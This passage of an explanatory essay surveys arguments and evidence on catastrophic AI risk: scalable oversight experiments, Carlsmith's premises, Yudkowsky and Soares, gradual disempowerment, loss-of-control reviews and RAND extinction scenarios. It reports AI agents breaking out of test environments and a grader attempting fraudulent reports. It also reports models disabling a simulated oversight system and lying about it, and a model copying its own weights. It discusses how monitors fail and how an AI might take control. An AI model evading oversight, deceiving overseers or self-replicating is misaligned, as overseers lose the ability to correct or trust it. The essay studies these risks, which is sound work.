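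The match is imperfect, because under the theory such behaviour should arise without anyone training it, but OpenAI's training had rewarded something close to it. The agents also showed no sign of wanting power for any purpose beyond the test. Still, people who took the theory seriously had reason to expect agents to break out of their test environments, even if they could not have predicted how or where.

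The evidence for premise 4 is weaker. Once people understood what was happening, they stopped the tests, locked away the model and changed the passwords. Nobody permanently lost control. But people failed to notice the problem at first, and they can't use an off switch in time unless they know something is wrong.

### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

If people can't follow everything a system does, perhaps they can still train it well. The OpenAI team that Sutskever and Leike led tested a version of this hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. They used a weak model in place of human supervisors and a strong one in place of a superintelligence. First they taught a model of about GPT-2's ability to do a task. Then they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. A student that only imitated its teacher would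 end up no better than the teacher. They therefore measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the researchers trained it to favour its own confident answers over the teacher's. Apparently it could already do the tasks, and the poor labels were enough to indicate which one was wanted. On predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, the student usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

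Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem might be harder. GPT-4's training data included a lot of human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superintelligence may need to do things that no human has written about. A superintelligence might also be very good at predicting its supervisors' mistakes, and so could learn to repeat them. The experiment also could not test what happens when a model has a reason to mislead its teacher, because GPT-4 had none.

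In a later experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two strong models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Weaker models acting as judges picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without the debate. So a judge can sometimes use one strong model to expose another's false claims, at least when the debaters can quote a text that settles the question.

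*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, examined how oversight fares as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system widens. It rated both on a scale like the one used for chess. When the overseer was rated 400 points lower, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debates, but only 10 per cent of the time when it had to find a flaw hidden in a program. The rates fell further as the gap grew. These are games with made-up stakes, and the numbers would not carry over to a real laboratory. But success in overseeing a stronger system clearly depends on the task, and finding something that the system has deliberately hidden is among the harder ones.

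Companies already rely on AI to supervise AI, and some of the incidents of 2026 involved failures by these supervisors. The automated grader in the hospital-data case marked the agent's answers correct or incorrect but did not consistently object to how the agent had got the data. On 6 October, another of OpenAI's graders tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. These graders were not much weaker than the systems they graded, so their failures had little to do with a gap in intelligence.

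Most of the surprises since 2022 also came from systems no smarter than the people trying to predict them. GPT-4o astonished Betley and colleagues, but it was no smarter than they were. The false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. These cases show that neural networks are opaque and that people forecast them badly, which supports Musk's complaint to Sunak about inscrutable numbers. They do not test Vinge's principle, which concerns minds smarter than the people predicting them.

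Mathematics comes closest to testing whether people can predict an AI that outperforms them. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture about distances until a model refuted it with a construction they had missed for eighty years. People could check that result, and the task gave the model no incentive to hide anything. Better tools may make AI systems easier to understand, as Zhang and colleagues' work suggests, but even perfect tools would not overcome Vinge's principle that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. People have also misjudged systems no smarter than themselves, so they have little reason to expect to do better with smarter ones.

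## How the research literature argues for catastrophic risk

Researchers were writing about catastrophic risk from AI long before Musk's 2023 interviews, and several have spelled out the premises, mechanisms and probabilities that he left vague. Some describe AI systems taking control from people who want to keep it. Others argue that people could cause a catastrophe with AI's help, or gradually give up control, even if AI never becomes far smarter than humans.

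### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the most explicit version of the argument that AI could take control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

He was writing about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. Such a system also makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands the world well enough to predict what it would gain from having power over people. It need not be superintelligent, since it could be superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at everything else.

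| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the premises above it are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
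| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure is the product of the six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The estimate is the product of six probabilities, so small changes to several of them can double it. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the original 5 per cent to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent.

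Carlsmith found the third premise hard to judge. Developers adjust a system until its behaviour scores well, without directly choosing or understanding its objectives, so it may end up seeking power in unintended ways. But the system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor what it does. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems unless the system deliberately hid them. Even so, a company might release a system it had doubts about, either for profit or because a less careful competitor was about to release one.

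Carlsmith also expected smaller failures to come first. An AI might steal money or seize infrastructure, and people would respond with recalls, laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to cut back on nuclear power. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 look like early warnings of this kind. But he saw several ways the response could fall short. AI could improve too fast for people to learn from each failure. Safe methods could cost more than risky ones, putting careful companies at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term aims could behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk.

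Multiplying probabilities like this tends to give a lower answer the more steps an argument has, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 1. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, and twelve give 28. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith knew of the problem and added a version with three premises. It also comes to about 5 per cent, but he had tried to make the two versions agree, so it is not an independent check. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from roughly 1 to 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The six premises also leave out other routes to the same catastrophe, so their product is a lower bound on his overall estimate of the risk.

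The itemised list is more useful than the total because it shows where people disagree. Thorstad's objections, for example, are mostly to premises 3 to 5. Someone who thinks the first two premises have now come true, or nearly so, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent.

Unpredictability is not one of Carlsmith's six premises. He mentions barriers to understanding AI only as one of several things that would make it hard to give a system safe objectives. He is also more careful than Musk about the comparison with chimpanzees, which he calls "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

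He does explain why ordinary control might fail, which Musk's premise 4 does not. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is terrible, but it does not resist being cleaned up. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to correct it, and it might win if it were better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion. Such a capable opponent would be difficult to control even if they understood its aims perfectly.

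### The case of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Their conclusion, which Lawfare quotes, is that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can become far smarter than people, because no law of physics reserves the best minds for biology.
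2. Developers grow these machines instead of designing them. They choose a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, but nobody chooses what the resulting machine will want.
3. The machine will therefore want things its makers did not intend.
4. The best way to get those things will not include keeping people alive and free.
5. People will be in the way, as rivals or as users of resources, and the machine will be able to get rid of them.

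Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that making an AI is a bit like growing an organism, and that building a superhuman one soon would be "a death sentence". Musk made a similar point when he spoke to Sunak about AI's inscrutable numbers, but only to explain why AI is unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more specifically that people can't check an AI's goals if they can't read its numbers.

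The third step of the argument relies partly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was full of energy. People came to want the sweetness itself, and once they were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no energy in them, such as sucralose, which nobody observing early humans would have predicted. Similarly, training might lead an AI to pursue something that went along with pleasing its users, and a superintelligence might find a way to get that thing without any users.

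The comparison shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it is weak evidence about how much the two will differ in an AI. Developers can test a model, examine its internal activity and retrain it before release, while natural selection involved no such checks on what early humans planned to do. Humans also still have many children, despite sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that retraining corrects only the faults developers notice, and that a superintelligence would have far more power than humans do to pursue its odd tastes fully.

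The book also tells a story about how the catastrophe might happen, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its company and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real events to follow this story, since they claim to foresee only the outcome. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

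In Carlsmith's scheme, even someone who assumes that the systems exist and that companies want to use them would have to give the last four premises an average of nearly 99 per cent each to be 95 per cent sure of catastrophe. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the premises are connected. A machine clever enough to hide its aims during testing is probably also clever enough to defeat later attempts to correct it. Carlsmith already allows for some of this, since he estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on whether there will be a long period in which AI systems fail in harmful but correctable ways. Carlsmith thinks there may well be, while they expect the lessons of such a period not to hold for the first system strong enough to overpower humanity.

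### Bengio's case against agents

Bengio, who signed the pause letter in March 2023, published a longer argument that October with Hinton and colleagues from several countries, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* later appeared in *Science*. Its co-authors include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is relevant to the common objection that China would ignore such warnings.

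In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio and his co-authors were concerned that companies were moving from chatbots, which answer questions, to general systems that act on their own and pursue goals. The abstract, which the research organisation RAND reprints, lists large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". So they treated loss of control as one extreme risk among several, and connected it with autonomy as well as ability.

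In early 2025 Bengio put even more weight on autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity. They focus on loss of control because it could lead to human extinction, and they accept that opinions vary on how likely it is. They argue that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. Musk reasoned similarly when he called the probability of civilisation's destruction small but non-trivial.

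Their proposed alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without having goals in the world. It resembles Musk's idea of a machine that tries to understand the universe, but Musk wanted his machine to be curious, which would give it a reason to run experiments and gather resources. A Scientist AI would have no goal of learning more, and would only report what follows from the evidence it has.

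If this worked, people could use highly intelligent AI without most of the danger that Omohundro and Carlsmith describe. But the AI's owners could easily undo the safeguard. For example, they could ask which plan is most likely to bankrupt a competitor, have a simple program carry out the answer, and repeat the process every minute. This would amount to running an agent. Companies also have strong reasons to build agents directly, because agents can do whole jobs. A more modest use of a Scientist AI is to check what less trustworthy agents propose to do.

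### Misuse, races and accidents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, also advised Musk's xAI when it launched in July 2023. His account of the danger is much broader than Musk's. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name four sources of catastrophe, and only the last requires an AI to turn against people:

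| Source | Cause | How it could lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intention | Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon |
| AI races | Competition | Armies or companies hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do |
| Organisational risks | Accident | A laboratory with poor safety habits makes a disastrous mistake |
| Rogue AIs | The system itself | An AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend |

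*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates malicious use with an experiment on a program that searched for new medicines. Its makers normally penalised toxic molecules, but this time they rewarded toxicity. Within six hours the program had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Nobody made them, and turning a list of molecules into a working weapon would take much more work. But the program was not generally smarter than a chemist, and a tiny change made it dangerous.

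One accident cited in the literature happened at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, pleasant text. Someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the most obscene text it could, and nobody stopped it until the next morning. Nothing else comes as close to the inversion that Musk feared, but the cause was a coding error rather than anything in the machine's nature.

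These sources of risk can also combine. Competition gives a company a reason to shorten its tests, shorter tests make accidents more likely, and an accident could release a system with bad goals. OpenAI's slow response before the Hugging Face breach was an organisational failure in this sense, because staff let the test continue despite an alarm. Musk illustrated the race by calling for a pause and then launching another competitor.

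Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two mechanisms by which AIs could go rogue. In proxy gaming, a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track, as a pupil might learn the answers to a test instead of the subject. In goal drift, a system's goals change over time, so a system that was safe at release might become unsafe. Neither mechanism requires the system to be smarter than its makers, although a smarter system could do more damage.

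Concern about misuse is easier to support than concern about superintelligence, because people have started wars and released nerve gas before and need no new motive. It is less clear that misuse would destroy civilisation, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and time, and defenders can use AI too. Musk mentioned deepfakes and weapons without saying how they related to his main warning. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat misuse as a separate route to catastrophe, one that remains open even if AI never becomes far smarter than people.

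### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary economic and political incentives could erode human influence, without any single transformative advance in AI. In the catastrophe they describe, no AI attacks anyone, and every AI may do what its owner asks.

Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, they would need people less. This already happens on a small scale in some oil-rich countries, where oil revenue makes the government less dependent on its citizens' taxes, so it can more easily ignore them.

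The losses could then reinforce one another. As AI earned a larger share of income, governments would depend more on taxing the companies that ran it, and those companies would gain influence over the law. People might want to stop the process, but a firm or country that kept humans in charge out of principle would fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think that preventing the outcome would take a great deal of deliberate effort.

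Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND tried to make part of this measurable, using the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways in which people could lose their say. AI could replace them in a decision, join the group that decides, or choose the options they see. He considers the last the hardest to notice. For example, a hospital board could vote freely on three budgets without knowing about the 997 others that an AI had excluded.

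Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. An organisation could record these trends today. He also argues that the loss of human control could be permanent, because the AI systems in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of connected institutions would be slow and expensive.

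In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" when it comes from an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and "accumulative" when it builds up from many smaller harms. In the accumulative case, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the harms weaken society's ability to recover until a critical event triggers a collapse. For example, a country with constant fraud, distrusted elections and fragile power grids might not survive a shock it would have absorbed twenty years earlier.

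An accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit's scenario of gradual disempowerment could leave a rich and orderly world in which people no longer matter. That world would resemble Musk's "uber-nanny" scenario, except that nobody would have intended it.

One weakness of the slow scenarios is that AI has to keep advancing while the society that produces it deteriorates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Chip factories need stable electricity, worldwide trade and customers with money. If mass unemployment led to unrest, or if collapsing trust damaged trade, AI development might stall well before people lost their influence. The assumption is more plausible in Kulveit's version, where the economy keeps growing, than in one where harms accumulate until society collapses.

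It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If a few hundred people owned most of the AI, they might gain the power everyone else lost. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but it would be a familiar kind of tyranny, with humans still in control. For people to lose control altogether, the owners would have to become as dependent on their machines as everyone else. The argument relies on this further step, which competition among the owners might bring about.

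### The evidence for loss of control

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The writing group included Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, but also Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report. The review therefore shows what people with very different views were willing to be associated with. It makes no policy recommendations.

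Its definition of loss of control is strict. AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold together:

- The systems have the abilities needed to undermine human control.
- They have a tendency to use those abilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

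The abilities relevant to loss of control are specific ones, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitoring and making copies of oneself, rather than superhuman intelligence in general. In laboratory tests, models showed simple versions of some of these abilities. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In another experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they tended to lose track of long tasks. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and their co-authors concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

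The risk depends on how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it, and researchers have found that experts disagree about all three. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Building more capable models will settle some questions about ability, but where AI is used depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make.

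Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control might require, including self-preservation, deception and autonomous replication, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

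They called the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations, and they warned against reading the phrase as a low probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two available studies on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. No study gave strong evidence that its results would carry over to the real world. For the most dangerous abilities, such evidence may never be available, because nobody can responsibly release an AI to see whether it can spread across the internet.

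Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a verdict this cautious is somewhat more credible. The review also tended to include influential studies with striking results, and still found the case only weakly plausible. However, it covers models released only up to mid-2025, which was a long time ago in this field.

The two reviews seem to disagree about whether models know what situation they are in. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors write that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and his co-authors judge the evidence for "situational awareness" to be slightly negative. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. A model may write in its reasoning that a task looks like a test, and overseers have to worry about that whatever the cause. Some of the studies Uuk's team examined instead asked models questions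 about themselves, which a model can answer correctly because it memorised the answers in training.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined that summer's Hugging Face breach. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Rudaw reported that in July the panel had found no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control.

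The breach fills part of the gap that Uuk and his co-authors identified, because nobody staged it. It is good evidence that agents will cheat and get around restrictions outside an experiment, but much weaker evidence about self-preservation or long-term plans, since the agents were trying to pass a test. The panel rightly avoided both predicting a severe loss of control and treating uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable.

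Whether people lost control that summer depends on the definition. Under the strict definition they did not, because OpenAI ended the tests and shut the agents out. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI, and OpenAI was arguably in that situation for several weeks. Uuk and his co-authors say developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Following Yampolskiy, they hold that people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict. This claim, which is also Musk's premise 4, is too strong, because Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable but always legal.

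### RAND's extinction scenarios

Most of this literature is about whether AI could take control, and much less of it is about how everyone might die. In 2025, a team at RAND, which became known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical of the idea. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it by trying to find one.

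Nuclear war failed the test of whether it could kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and spread out for these to kill them all directly. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But an AI could probably design several pathogens that together killed nearly everyone they reached. It would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

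Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, though an AI would have to arrange for the gases to be made without anyone stopping it.

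The team did not confirm its hypothesis, because it found two routes to extinction that it could not rule out. It concluded that each would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and keep its secret, and continue working after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

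The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, objects that RAND considered these steps in the wrong order. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide a gas factory from inspectors. It could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in many genocides without advanced technology, and take as long as it liked. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the hard part, which is how the AI would gain that much control while people can still resist. RAND's requirements about physical systems and human helpers apply at that stage too.

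The study also covers only the means of destruction that RAND's team could think of. Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence might find others. That is possible, but his argument offers no way to estimate how likely it is. RAND's calculations are still useful because they show how much physical work it would take to kill everyone if no easier method exists.

RAND's findings are reassuring about human extinction, but not about civilisational catastrophe. A nuclear war that spared a few hundred million people would still fit Musk's April 2023 warning about civilisation, but not his September remark about everyone's death. The findings therefore make his September claim look considerably less likely than his April one.

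### Where Musk and the literature differ

| | Musk in 2023 | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares | Hendrycks and co-authors | Kulveit and co-authors | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far smarter than humans | Central | Only at tasks that bring power | Central | Not needed for most of the risks | Not needed | Specific abilities matter more |
| Unpredictability | Central | Makes safe objectives harder to achieve | Applies to methods, not to the result | One difficulty among many | Not needed | Developers cannot fully predict what training produces |
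| Misaligned goals | Hinted at with the genie | Central | Central | One of four sources | Not needed in any single AI | The usual reason for a harmful tendency |
| Human misuse | Mentioned separately | Left out | Not needed | One of four sources | Not needed | Mostly a separate risk |
| Sudden or gradual | Not specified | Either | Sudden | Either | Gradual | Either |

Musk and nearly all of these writers believe that AI could gain great power over the world, and that people should take even a small chance of permanent ruin seriously. The second belief does not depend on any theory of machine minds, which may be why people who disagree about almost everything else can sign the same warnings.

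The literature is much more precise about goals than Musk, who gave no mechanism for disaster. Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, attributes the danger to a system that has goals its makers did not intend and can resist correction. They also argue that developers cannot yet tell what goals their training has produced, which is a narrower claim than that AI is hard to predict. Researchers can test this claim and might eventually solve the problem behind it, whereas the limit in Vinge's principle is permanent.

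The largest difference is that much of the literature doesn't assume superintelligence. A terrorist with a capable AI model, a careless laboratory or an economy that no longer needs workers could do enormous harm while AI was still worse than people at many things. These arguments would still hold if Thorstad were right to doubt an intelligence explosion and Narayanan were right that adoption will be slow, although people would then have more time to respond.

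The risks these arguments describe also need different remedies. Suppose developers had a perfect instrument for reading a neural network's goals. It would remove much of the support for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since nobody would have to release a system whose goals they could not check. It would make Carlsmith's third premise less likely, though a reckless company might ignore the instrument's findings. It would do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI were honest, predictable and obedient.

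## How likely the warners think catastrophe is, and what they conclude from it

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach his estimate and gave reasons for each. Most people who warn of catastrophe give a single figure without explaining how they reached it. AI researchers call this figure "p(doom)", half as a joke, and for years hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it. That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views and that millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

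### Musk, Hinton and Hubinger

In April 2023 Musk called the risk "non-trivial" without giving a number or a timeframe. He gave his first well-known figure in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, where he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent. He gave the same range in March 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026).

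He has been vaguer since. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, twice asked him whether he still believed in a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. He first said that the risk was "not zero", and then talked about the heat death of the universe. IBTimes UK reports that he repeated his old estimate, but in those exchanges the figure came from her questions. In December he told the magazine Tablet that a natural disaster, a world war or AI could always bring humanity to the edge of extinction (Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026)).

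In 2023 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10 per cent. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10 to 20 per cent. In a talk earlier that year, he had said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he gave the lower range to take account of people who disagreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

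The BBC asked Hinton about this estimate the same week. He called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1 per cent very foolish, but said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

The three men's figures are far from independent, though they seem to agree. Musk took his from Hinton. Hinton's is a compromise between his own opinion and other people's, and his September answer was a reaction to Hubinger's.

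### Surveys and forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and co-authors, the same survey that gave even odds of machines outdoing human workers at everything by 2047. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

They asked about catastrophe in three ways and gave each version to different researchers. When they asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 per cent. It was also 5 per cent when they limited the question to the next 100 years. When they asked how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10 per cent. Catastrophe from losing control of AI is a special case of catastrophe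 from AI, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The "average" AI researcher's estimate can therefore be 5 per cent or 16 per cent, depending on whether the median or the mean is used. Wording affected the forecasts of timing even more. The date of 2047 came from researchers asked about tasks, while those asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a median of 2116.

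A newer and much smaller survey by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Many experts therefore have an opinion about the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. This weakens either side's appeal to what most researchers believe.

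The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups debated for months, with rewards for good arguments, and ended up nearly as far apart as before.

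| Who and when | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2023 | "Civilization destruction" | Not stated | "Non-trivial" |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16% |
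| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | Not stated | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Median 12% |
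| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Median 2.1% |

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

The estimates depend heavily on which outcome they cover. The same experts thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, although both have the same cause and deadline. The harsher forms of Musk's uber-nanny would count as disempowerment in Grace's survey but not towards Hubinger's figure, because everyone would still be alive.

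The same probability of catastrophe implies a higher annual risk if it covers a shorter period. Hinton used to think the danger might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and he now thinks it may be ten years away or less, according to iFeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). His estimate of the probability has hardly changed in that time. If the risk is the same every year, a 15 per cent chance over thirty years is about 5 per cent per decade, while a 10 per cent chance per decade comes to 27 per cent over thirty years. On these assumptions, his estimate of the risk per decade has about doubled. In October he was again talking about the coming decades, so he may not intend his figures to be used this precisely.

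In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. When the researchers asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40 per cent and the sceptics said 30 per cent. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon the harm would come.

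Estimates also depend on what people assume. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods. Hubinger's 10 per cent doesn't assume that anyone will build one, so it allows for the chance that none arrives in the next ten years. If he put the chance of one arriving at 70 per cent, his estimate would rise to about 14 per cent once it had arrived.

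People also disagree about what others will do. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, though one expects governments to step in and the other expects them to do nothing. The first considers the technology much more dangerous. If a warning leads people to take precautions, its estimate can turn out too high, as can a doctor's estimate of a smoker's risk if the warning persuades the smoker to quit.

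### What a number without a model is worth

In the autumn of 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure as neither science nor research. Hinton replied in The Guardian that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over (iFeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026)).

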